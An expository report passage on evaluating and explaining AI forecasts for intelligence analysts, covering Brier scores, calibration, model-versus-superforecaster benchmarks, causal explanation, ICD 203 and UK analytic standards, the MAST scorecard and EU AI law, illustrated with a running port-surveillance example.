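The boundary between chance and what an analyst can find out depends on who is forecasting. A captain may have already made a decision that the model can only treat as chance, and the analyst could learn of it from a human source close to the captain.

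### Calibration and the Brier score

If the port model were well calibrated, about 35 of its 50 forecasts near 70% would have come true. Only 28 (56%) did, so the model has been overconfident.

The Brier score, which Le and colleagues used to compare people's house-price judgements, is an average of squared errors. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then for *N* forecasts

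Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, because every error is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The 50 port forecasts did slightly worse:

(28 × 0.3² + 22 × 0.7²) ÷ 50 = (2.52 + 10.78) ÷ 50 ≈ 0.27

If 35 of the 50 ships had sailed, as the model implied, the score would have been 0.21.

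Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and it gives a developer no reason to train a model to overstate its confidence.

Fifty forecasts are a small sample. A perfectly calibrated model would do at least this badly about 2.5% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 41% to 70%. If many of the forecasts concerned the same few ships or the same stormy week, they amount to fewer than 50 independent tests, and the interval should be wider.

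The score for one group of forecasts also doesn't show whether the model is useful overall. Suppose it made another 150 forecasts near 20%.

| Forecasts | Number | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 70% | 50 | 28 (56%) | 0.266 |
| Near 20% | 150 | 30 (20%) | 0.160 |
| All | 200 | 58 (29%) | 0.187 |

Someone who ignored the details of every ship and always said 29% would score 0.206, so the model beats the base rate. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973, which Li and colleagues also use, shows why. It splits the score into three parts:

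Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.187 ≈ 0.005 − 0.024 + 0.206

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for separating events that happen often from events that happen rarely. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are split, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers these questions. Overconfidence worsens the model's score a little, but the model improves its score more by picking out ships that are nearly twice as likely to sail as the average ship (56% against 29%). The analyst should keep using the model but treat its 70% forecasts as closer to 56%.

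### Why a list of drivers cannot replace the record

The model could have written a convincing list of drivers for each of those 50 forecasts, including the 22 for ships that stayed. A reader who saw only one ship's list would have had no warning that such forecasts fail 44% of the time.

A list of drivers also does little to explain why the estimate is one number rather than another. A food delivery and a cleared deck suggest that the ship will leave soon, but an analyst could cite the same two facts for an estimate of 55% or 90%. If a language model wrote the list, the drivers it names may not be what influenced its estimate, as the tests of written rationales showed.

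Drivers also help because the record is an average over 50 ships, and this ship may not be typical. If the analyst learns that the food went to the ship at the next berth, one of the reasons for the 70% no longer holds, and a table of past scores would not have shown that.

### How well language models forecast

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions,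 searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

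*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects to the claim of parity because ForecastBench compares improving machines with a human baseline from 2024. The institute lists this among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Wilson's comparison avoids the problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

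An objection by the pseudonymous writer Dominus matters more for analysts. ForecastBench takes about half its questions from forecasting platforms and gives entrants the current market price. *The Copier Line* (2026) tested whether entrants improved on that price. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either. An entrant could therefore score well on these questions by repeating the price. That score wouldn't show how well it forecasts questions that have no market, such as whether a particular ship will leave a closed berth.

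Models do much worse without a price or a search tool. Li and colleagues gave six models released in 2024 and 2025 only the text of each question. On events after the models' training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall rate of "yes" answers scored 0.216, so reading the question improved the Claude models' scores by only 0.024 to 0.033. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is worse than always giving the overall rate. These are no longer the best models, and forecasting systems normally search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

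A model with a good overall score may still forecast poorly on the analyst's subject. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitical questions, its best category, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst. The test had only 34 geopolitical questions, so the gap may be partly luck. But a service that replaced one model with the other because their overall scores were similar would have missed it. The explanation should give the record of the version in use on questions about ships.

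It should also come from forecasts logged before the events. Developers often test a system on events that have already happened, and the answers can leak in through the training data or a search engine. Telling the model to ignore them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore an outcome and models that had no information about it.

### Whether the stated confidence can be trusted

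Several results suggest that a model's stated probabilities need correcting. Li and colleagues cite a study of 300 questions from the betting site Kalshi in which leading models were systematically overconfident and most did worse than the base rate. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple correction improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is small, but it would have been close to zero if the bots had been well calibrated.

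The correction, known as Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past forecasts and outcomes:

log-odds of corrected forecast = *a* + *b* × log-odds of original forecast

For the 200 port forecasts, *a* is about −0.38 and *b* is about 0.73 (using natural logarithms). The formula changes a 70% forecast to 56% and leaves a 20% forecast unchanged. It would change a new 90% forecast to 77%, but this is an extrapolation because no earlier forecasts were near 90%.

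An analyst who receives a corrected figure should also see the original. The listed drivers explain the model's original estimate of 70%, and the correction to 56% comes entirely from its track record. An analyst who saw only "56%" above a list of strong reasons to expect a departure might wonder what lowered the estimate and invent an explanation.

Corrections go out of date because models do. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Searching for current information reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. The same synthesis describes bots that mistook an open question for one already decided and gave near-certain forecasts. In the port case, a similar error would be a 99% forecast based on an article about the ship's previous departure. The date beside each driver would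 let the analyst catch this error.

### Forecasting with an assistant

A person who consults a good forecasting system may still make a poor forecast. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran an experiment on this with 991 members of the public, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023, the participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. They could chat with an assistant while they worked.

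One group had GPT-4-Turbo instructed to behave like a superforecaster by starting from similar past events, giving the evidence on both sides and stating its uncertainty. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. The answers were quantities, so the researchers measured error as the distance from the true value instead of using a Brier score, and scaled it to average it across questions.

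| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants reduced error, by 24% and 28%, and the difference could easily be chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

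When the researchers asked the poor assistant directly, its forecast of migrant arrivals was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Participants who used the poor assistant did about as well on that question as the control group, so they can't simply have copied its answer. Its forecast of the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, yet its users did better on that question than the other groups.

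The comparison with the control group is hard to interpret because the control assistant used a weaker model and gave no forecasts. The benefit may have come from better facts, from having any number to start from, or from discussing the problem with a more capable model. The experiment can't show that the good assistant's reasons helped, because no group received its forecasts without the reasons.

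A team whose members all consult the same tool may also end up sharing its mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the error of each group's median forecast, a simple way of combining many people's answers. Without the Bitcoin question, the error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the poor assistant. The poor assistant seems to have shifted people's forecasts in the same direction, so their mistakes no longer cancelled out. With the Bitcoin question included, the poor assistant's group had the lowest error, so the evidence is far from conclusive. As in face matching, analysts could still protect themselves with little effort by recording their own estimates before consulting the tool.

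### Words and numbers

The analyst then has to pass the forecast on, often in words such as "likely". Van Gerwen and colleagues report that people interpret such words differently, even when the service has defined them. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another 80%, and each would send a patrol boat at anything above 60%, they will act differently on the same sentence without knowing that they disagree about what it means.

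In one study that van Gerwen and colleagues describe, less experienced analysts were overconfident when they used numbers, but numbers were generally associated with more accurate predictions and less risky decisions. In another study, combining words and numbers worked about as well as numbers alone for estimating probabilities, and both worked better than words alone. A service that wants to keep its customary words can therefore add numbers to them without losing accuracy.

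Some researchers argue that words such as "likely" convey more than a probability, and suggest using them in arguments and keeping numbers for estimates. This fits the analyst's work fairly well. A colleague who reads "The ship will probably leave because the crew has taken on food" can object to the reason, while "70%" allows someone to check the forecast later with a Brier score, which requires a numerical probability.

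Forecasts can also show probability with pictures instead of words. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US, cite an experiment that compared verbal and visual ways of showing probability to intelligence analysts. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the words than in the pictures, but they were inconsistent with every format. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) describes an exploratory project to find visual conventions for marking uncertainty in summaries that language models write.

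Dreslin and Baweja are mainly concerned that nobody knows how analysts use uncertainty figures from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI tools. They planned to interview analysts at four US national laboratories, first about how they handle uncertainty now and then about sample outputs that express it in different ways. They had not run the study when they published the plan in July 2025. The interviews would record analysts' preferences, and the researchers propose a later experiment to measure whether different formats change analysts' accuracy and their reliance on the output.

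A review of earlier work suggests that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain, not merely that it is. For the port forecast, one line would be enough: "70%, mainly because the state of the propeller is unknown." This also shows the analyst what to find out.

### Drivers, what-if questions and causes

A decision-maker who reads that a food delivery raised the forecast chance of a ship leaving port may wonder whether stopping the next delivery would keep it there. Two common kinds of explanation seem to answer this question: feature attribution, and what-if explanations, which show the new forecast after an input is changed. Developers use both to explain risk scores, which are forecasts about a person or thing, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital.

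A hypothetical model for a busier port has learned from the records of 1,000 ships. The records show whether each ship took on food but not what the captain was planning. Captains who plan to leave usually order food, but the food itself has no effect on whether a ship sails.

| | Food delivered | No food delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Captain plans to leave | 400 ships, 340 sail | 100 ships, 85 sail |
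| Captain plans to stay | 100 ships, 10 sail | 400 ships, 40 sail |
| **All ships** | **500 ships, 350 sail (70%)** | **500 ships, 125 sail (25%)** |

The model forecasts 70% for ships with a delivery and 25% for the others, and it is perfectly calibrated. Feature attribution and the what-if explanation both describe the model correctly. Feature attribution assigns 45 percentage points to the delivery, which is the difference between the two forecasts. The what-if explanation is that the forecast would be 25% without the delivery.

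Now the decision-maker has someone stop the food van. The model's forecast falls to 25%, but the captains' plans have not changed, so 350 of the 500 ships that ordered food will still sail. The true figure for these ships remains 70%. Statisticians write do(…) for a change that someone imposes, to separate it from one that they merely observe. Across all 1,000 ships,

P(sails | no food) = 25%

P(sails | do(no food)) = 475 ÷ 1,000 = 47.5%

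The what-if explanation gives a person the first of these numbers when they are asking for the second. More data wouldn't fix this, because the model's forecasts are already exactly right for the ships it observes.

The 25% is correct as a response to new evidence. If the analyst discovers that the van was delivering to another ship, and knows nothing else about the captain's plans, the forecast should fall to 25%. Analysts can therefore use what-if explanations to decide which facts to check, provided they don't present these explanations as advice about what to do to the ship.

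To answer the decision-maker, a model has to represent what influences what. If it included the captain's plan, it could compare ships with the same plan and find that the delivery makes no difference. Whether or not food is delivered, 85% of ships sail when the captain plans to leave and 10% when the captain plans to stay. But the model could reach this conclusion only if someone had measured the captains' plans or a good substitute, and had worked out that plans lead to deliveries and not the reverse, neither of which feature attribution can do.

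The same difficulty arises when an analyst asks a language model "what if?" in ordinary English. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if a certain party wins an election. The party might win because the economy is already bad, so a "yes" wouldn't show that its victory would harm the economy. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary forecasts, and that experts he spoke to still rated them below the top superforecasters.

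He says one possible remedy is to have the model forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the factor of interest. At least one company tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method would depend on including the right circumstances. Leaving out the captain's plan would make food look like a cause. Holding too many circumstances fixed can hide a real cause. For example, if stopping the fuel barge would delay the ship by leaving its tanks empty, comparing ships with equally full tanks would show no effect.

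The institute is testing models' causal forecasts in a strategy game, *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody can rerun events at the port this way, so the analyst can write that ships which take on food usually sail soon afterwards, but can write that stopping the food would keep this ship in port only if the service has evidence from cases where someone stopped deliveries.

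## Standards for the content of explanations, and what reaches the decision-maker

Before the port judgement reaches a decision-maker, the analyst has to write it up under analytic standards that intelligence services developed for human reasoning. These standards specify much of what a written judgement must explain. An analyst who relies on a model can meet them only if the model supplies the material for those explanations, so the standards are also requirements for what the model must explain.

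### The nine US standards

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the directive to a 2004 law that drew on inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The law required ODNI to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished reports were timely, objective and properly argued.

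The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets five broad standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine more detailed tradecraft standards. The last column of the table applies these nine to the port case.

| Standard | What the analyst must do | What the analyst needs from the port models |
|---|---|---|
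| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | The age of the image, the origin of each report, and how the agent searched |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely the judgement is, how confident the analyst is in its basis, and what causes the doubt | The forecasting model's record, and a note that nobody knows the state of the propeller |
| 3. Distinguishing | Separate information, assumptions and judgements | Separate labels for "the berth is closed", "because of this cargo" and "the ship is delivering arms" |
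| 4. Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses and name signs that would change their likelihood | The best case for repairs, and what a new propeller on the quay would mean |
| 5. Relevance | Explain what the judgement means for the decision-maker | Very little, because the analyst knows the decision-maker better |
| 6. Argument | Give a clear main message, with the evidence for and against it | A link from each step of the argument to the report behind it |
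| 7. Consistency | Explain whether the judgement has changed, and why | The version of each model, and its earlier answers to the same question |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, precisely enough for someone to check it later | The exact event and deadline, and the results of past forecasts |
| 9. Visuals | Use images or charts where they are clearer than text | The original satellite image, with the detector's box drawn on it |

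Amendments since 2015 require annual training in the standards and strengthen the independence of the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias. The text still does not mention AI. It holds the analyst responsible for stating assumptions, even if the agent's output omitted them.

The second standard has a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Likely" means 55–80%, "roughly even chance" means 45–55% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. In the port case, the probability of an arms delivery was 69% if the two reports of weapons were independent, 43% if both came from the docker, and 50% if the analyst couldn't tell. The analyst would have to write "likely", "unlikely" or "roughly even chance" depending only on what they knew about the sources. The forecasting model's original 70% and the corrected 56% are both "likely", so a reader would not notice the correction unless the analyst put the number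 beside the word.

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. They could write: "The ship will probably sail by Thursday morning. We have low confidence in this judgement because we do not know whether its propeller works." A model's "confidence score" may be neither of these, as was the case with the one that misled the police analysts in Pan's sample answers. An analyst therefore needs to know what a score measures before translating it into the official terms.

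Under the seventh standard in ICD 203, analysts should explain how new information or different reasoning led to a changed judgement. This was easier before software took part in the reasoning. An AI agent's judgement may also change because the vendor updated the model. If the agent concluded "arms" last week and "repairs" today, the analyst has to find out whether the dockyard's note or an update caused the change. Running the old version of the model on the new reports would show which, if the service kept that version.

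Meeting the fourth standard may become harder as models write more of the first drafts. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI may steer analysts towards the most common interpretation, contrary to standards that value dissent. An agent asked for alternatives will readily list three, but if they are the obvious ones, the analyst meets the wording of the standard and gains little protection against surprise.

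The broader requirement to use all available sources also affects how an analyst reports an automated search. ICD 203 requires analysts to identify and address critical gaps in their information. If a sample suggests that the agent found only 43% of the relevant reports, the ones it missed are such a gap, even though the service already has them.

### Citing reports and citing models

A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), covers sources in more detail. Analysts must add an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote must identify the source well enough for an authorised reader to retrieve it. A short descriptor covers whatever affects the source's credibility, such as its access, its motives, possible deception and the age of its information.

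ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement about the sources as a group, including which matter most to the key judgements and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. In the port case, the analyst would use this statement to disclose that both reports of weapons came from one docker.

The endnotes must also cite the most original source suitable for use. An analyst who quotes the docker must therefore cite the report of his account, not the agent's summary of it, so someone at least has to find the report.

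ICD 206 is much less useful for explaining what the agent left out. Analysts may list background references, but not solely to show how widely they searched, and ODNI wants them to avoid exhaustive lists. The 28 reports that the agent read but didn't cite and the 3,960 that it never read have no obvious place in the endnotes. An analyst who delegated the search needs a separate log, because they can't describe it to a reviewer from memory as someone who did it themselves could.

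The directive's examples of a source include people, databases, emails and tweets, but not models. It allows ODNI to issue further standards for new kinds of source. *ODNI Issues Intelligence Community Standards Document* (Edwards, 2024) reports that ODNI released one such standard in December 2024, for open-source, publicly available and commercially available information. According to Federal News Network, it covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including classification models and generative AI. The standard is not about secret reports from a human source, so it may not settle how to cite an AI agent that has read them.

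ODNI's general directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, leaves the quality of analysis to older rules. It requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers and prohibits unlawful discrimination, but refers readers to ICD 203 for analytic bias. Another version, ODNI's *ICD 505*, has the same sentence about ICD 203 and adds a diversity official to those who must coordinate on unintended bias. US law requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep AI policies up to date, including rules on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*.

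Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to help agencies adopt AI faster. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency cannot "wait for a risk-free approach".

### The British standards

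British standards also owe much to failures over Iraq. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office now sets the Common Analytical Standards. These require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

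Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examined how AI could make these standards harder to meet. They work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Their analysis suggests what an analyst would have to ask of a model under each standard:

- **Comprehensive and rigorous:** Where did the model search? A system tuned to familiar data may search the same haystack again and again while ignoring the rest of the field.
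- **Clear, objective and auditable:** Which sources contributed to the output, and how reliable was each? A model can blend good and bad sources into one answer, and another model may then take that answer as its input.
- **Independent:** What biases might the training data contain? Analysts who think a computer is infallible may stop challenging it.
- **Relevant:** What question did the model answer? A badly framed question gets an irrelevant answer, and the analyst needs to know the subject well enough to notice.
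- **Timely:** How long will the output take to check? Corroborating it by hand could use up all the time the model saved.

Comprehensiveness is also a reason to use AI. Hughes and colleagues argue that if a tool can find patterns that people would miss, refusing to use it breaches the comprehensiveness standard. That argument depends on evidence that the tool finds more than it loses, and a service can get that evidence only by measuring recall.

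### Turning the standards into a scorecard

Reviewers use ICD 203 to judge reports, but an agency buying software has to judge the tool before anyone has used it to write one. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts the nine standards for this purpose. The scorecard, known as MAST, came out of a US government programme that brings together public and private analysts. A rater gives the system 0 to 3 points on each standard, from "poor" to "excellent".

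For example, a tool that summarises documents could earn a "good" for distinguishing its results from the underlying information if it stated how many reports each summary came from and linked to them. It would also need documents describing its data, the type of model and its assumptions, and its intended purpose. The same tool would score badly on alternatives if it offered only one summary when the data were too thin or noisy to support it. An image tool should offer a second possible detection when the picture is blurred.

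Blasch and colleagues acknowledge that a tool built for one job is unlikely to do well on every standard. Their three evaluations were illustrations, based on reports of earlier user tests. They had not yet tested whether the ratings matched the opinions of people who used a system.

### Facewise and READIT

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two test systems, each with one version designed to score high on MAST and another designed to score low. They recruited 177 professionals and analysed results from 169. Only 23 were intelligence analysts, all from the US Department of Homeland Security. The other 146 were airport security officers.

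The officers used Facewise, which compares a traveller's identity photo with a photo from the checkpoint and recommends "same" or "different". They judged 80 pairs of faces, recording their own answer before seeing the software's. Half of the pairs were difficult, many of them siblings. The software was right on more than 95% of the easy pairs but only about 60% of the difficult ones.

In the low version, officers saw little beyond the recommendation. The high version added a confidence score, warnings when confidence was low, and checks for expired or altered documents. A details page highlighted the facial features that had mattered most and described the people whose photos were used to train the system.

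The analysts used READIT, which groups and summarises documents, to find a hidden terrorist threat in news reports from a fictional city. They had about an hour to write a 250-word report, which four researchers compared with the correct answer. Both versions of READIT gave summaries. The high version also let analysts open the original documents, see which words had defined each group, and read about the models and their training data. The low version used colour to show how closely two topics were related, but didn't show the numbers or how they were calculated.

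Afterwards, participants rated the systems on MAST, scoring each standard from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, and answered questionnaires about trust. The table gives averages.

| Measure | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Perceived risk (1–5) | 2.67 | 3.10 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
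| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 274 seconds | 214 seconds |

The high version of Facewise scored significantly better on all nine standards, and the high version of READIT on six. Trust rose with MAST scores, which accounted for 31% of the variation in general trust among the officers and 58% among the analysts.

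Officers with the high version took significantly longer but were not significantly more accurate. Based on the published averages, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about half a point worse to four and a half points better, so a small benefit is possible. Analysts with the high version of READIT wrote slightly worse reports, but groups of 11 and 12 are too small to detect anything except a very large effect.

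Neither group of officers did better than someone who always accepted the algorithm's recommendation, who would have been right about 78% of the time (the average of 95% and 60%). The officers could have improved on the algorithm only by recognising which of its recommendations were wrong, and the extra information did not meaningfully help them do this.

### Why a high score can mislead

The MAST and trust ratings are both opinions, given by the same people at the end of the same session. Anyone who liked the system would probably have rated it well on both, which would account for part of the link between them. Each MAST question also came with a description of the relevant features. For example, people rating the low version of Facewise on logic read that it gave no information about how it reached its recommendations, so we would expect them to rate it lower than the other group did.

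MAST also gives credit for information regardless of its quality. Officers rated the high version of Facewise better on accuracy, by 2.82 to 2.42, although both versions used the same algorithm. The high version differed by letting them see a confidence score and read about the system's performance in training.

The software calculated that score from how far a pair of faces was from the cut-off between "same" and "different", using a formula that assumes a normal distribution. This calculation doesn't guarantee that the score is calibrated. Yet the score, or figures derived from it, contributed to the high version's features under five of the nine standards: uncertainty, alternatives, relevance, logic and accuracy. The "alternatives" in the high version were the probabilities that the faces were similar and dissimilar. The ICD 203 standard is more demanding and would call for alternatives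 such as the possibility that the two photos show siblings.

Salehi and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lack of improvement. Facewise's algorithm could have been better. In READIT, some analysts may have assumed that the largest bubbles on a chart were the most important topics. Bubble size showed how normal a topic was, and the task was to find something abnormal. Researchers also did not test whether people's trust matched the systems' reliability, though an officer who trusted Facewise more on sibling pairs would have been worse off.

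MAST is therefore better suited to finding missing information than to ranking systems. If a system scores zero for sourcing, a buyer knows that analysts won't be able to write their endnotes. A score of three means the information is on the screen, but someone still has to test whether it is correct and whether analysts use it.

### Designing for the scorecard

Cohen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Salehi's, turned MAST into a design method. Developers first decide what the system is for and set a target rating for each standard. They then propose features to reach the targets, draw mock-ups, and ask people outside the development team to rate the mock-ups. They repeat the cycle with working prototypes.

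Their account of designing READIT shows that people can rate a system favourably without a working version of it. The first version was meant to summarise social media posts, and the test scenario concerned public opinion about a new US consulate in London. The team showed a recorded walk-through to 43 people recruited online, who never used the tool. Those who saw the high version rated it better on eight of the nine standards and trusted it more. But advisers and pilot participants doubted the team could make it into a credible prototype, and there was no suitable dataset to test it on. The team abandoned it and designed the version the analysts later used.

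The analysts took about ten minutes longer with the high version of that system. That is a considerable addition to a task of about an hour, and the extra information did not measurably improve their reports. The extra reading might still be worthwhile if it prevented an occasional serious mistake, but the trial was too small to show whether it did.

Cohen and colleagues also examined which features were associated with trust. The page describing the system had the strongest association with analysts' belief that the system served their purposes, while the charts of topics were more closely associated with belief in its performance. The team recommends measuring people's decisions as well as their ratings when testing a prototype. A buyer could reasonably insist on this, because a developer paid to reach a target rating could do so by adding pages about the system.

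### What senior officials accepted

The analyst's judgement then goes to the decision-maker. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, asked CETaS to study this step. Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions about election security using results from a fictional but plausible classifier.

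The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more sceptically than they normally would other sources. A few wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the model. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. One said, "I know so little about AI", and felt unable to decide. People with technical knowledge dominated parts of the discussion and left the others out.

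Officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They considered its output a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. In the port case, they would probably accept that a ship was at the berth more readily than that it was delivering arms.

This instinct is sensible because an analyst can check a detection against the original image, but it is a poor substitute for a track record. Most of the port detector's flags were wrong, so an official who accepted them because ships are the kind of thing AI can identify would usually be misled. The exercise involved only 16 people, who knew researchers were watching and had no real system to judge. It took place before AI agents were in wide use.

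### How much detail to pass on

Hughes and colleagues describe a way to reduce the technical detail in stages. The analyst receives several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and condenses them into two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. The analyst then combines these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which helps determine which standard terms for probability and confidence appear in the assessment.

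A busy minister needs something as simple as a single rating, but the rating depends on which measure the analyst starts with. The port detector labels 99% of images correctly, but 15% of its flags are right, and either figure could be called "accuracy". The assessment should also name the main cause of doubt in words, since a single rating can't show it.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered presentation, in which the assessment itself always makes sense to someone without technical knowledge and technical annexes are available on request. For the port, the first layer might read: "A ship is at the closed berth. One docker says its cargo includes weapons, but the ship may have come in for repairs. Our search probably missed many relevant reports." An annex would give the search's estimated recall and its interval, the detector's record and the results of past forecasts.

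The interviewees generally thought most final reports would need to state only that AI had been involved, and that a minor use might not need a mention. Details about a tool can lead readers to give it too much weight. But if an error by the AI would invalidate the assessment, readers may need to know more. In the port example, the detector hardly needs a mention once the analyst has seen the ship in the image, but the search does need one because nobody has read the other reports.

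Hughes and colleagues also recommend standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings, and formal accreditation of AI systems. They cite evidence given to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with the statistics scientists showed him. A briefing would help with that, but it would help less with the uneven discussion in the exercise unless the less technical officials felt free to ask basic questions.

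The US sourcing standard released in December 2024, eight months after the study, sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reporting. This puts part of the first recommendation into practice for open-source material. The citation rules identify the tool, but a decision-maker also needs to know how much to doubt it.

### Who is owed an explanation

Analytic standards protect the reader of an assessment. General principles and laws on AI also protect other people, but the analyst is seldom the main person they protect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published four principles for explainable AI, which Blasch and colleagues summarise. The most detailed legal duties are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and its data protection law, the GDPR, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in case C-203/22 in February 2025.

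| Rule | Who is owed an explanation | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | The system's users | Evidence or reasons for each output that users can understand and that reflect how the system produced it. The system should also stay within the conditions it was designed for |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Instructions covering its accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its output |
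| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | Enough to understand its limits, resist overreliance, interpret its output and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom certain decisions seriously affect | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of that decision |
| GDPR, case C-203/22 | A person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |

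NIST's principles fit the analyst well, but they are voluntary. Article 14 is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to addressing the analyst, since a police analyst who checks a system's output may be one of the people overseeing it. It imposes duties on those who build and use the system, but doesn't give the analyst a personal right to an explanation. For some uses of remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

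Under the Act as adopted, all three articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. Organisations therefore need to check the dates in the amended text before relying on these articles.

None of the three articles would help the port analyst, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. The exemption depends on the use, so if the service lent its face-matching software to the port police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act could apply to that work. The police would then need documentation that the service might never have requested from the vendor.

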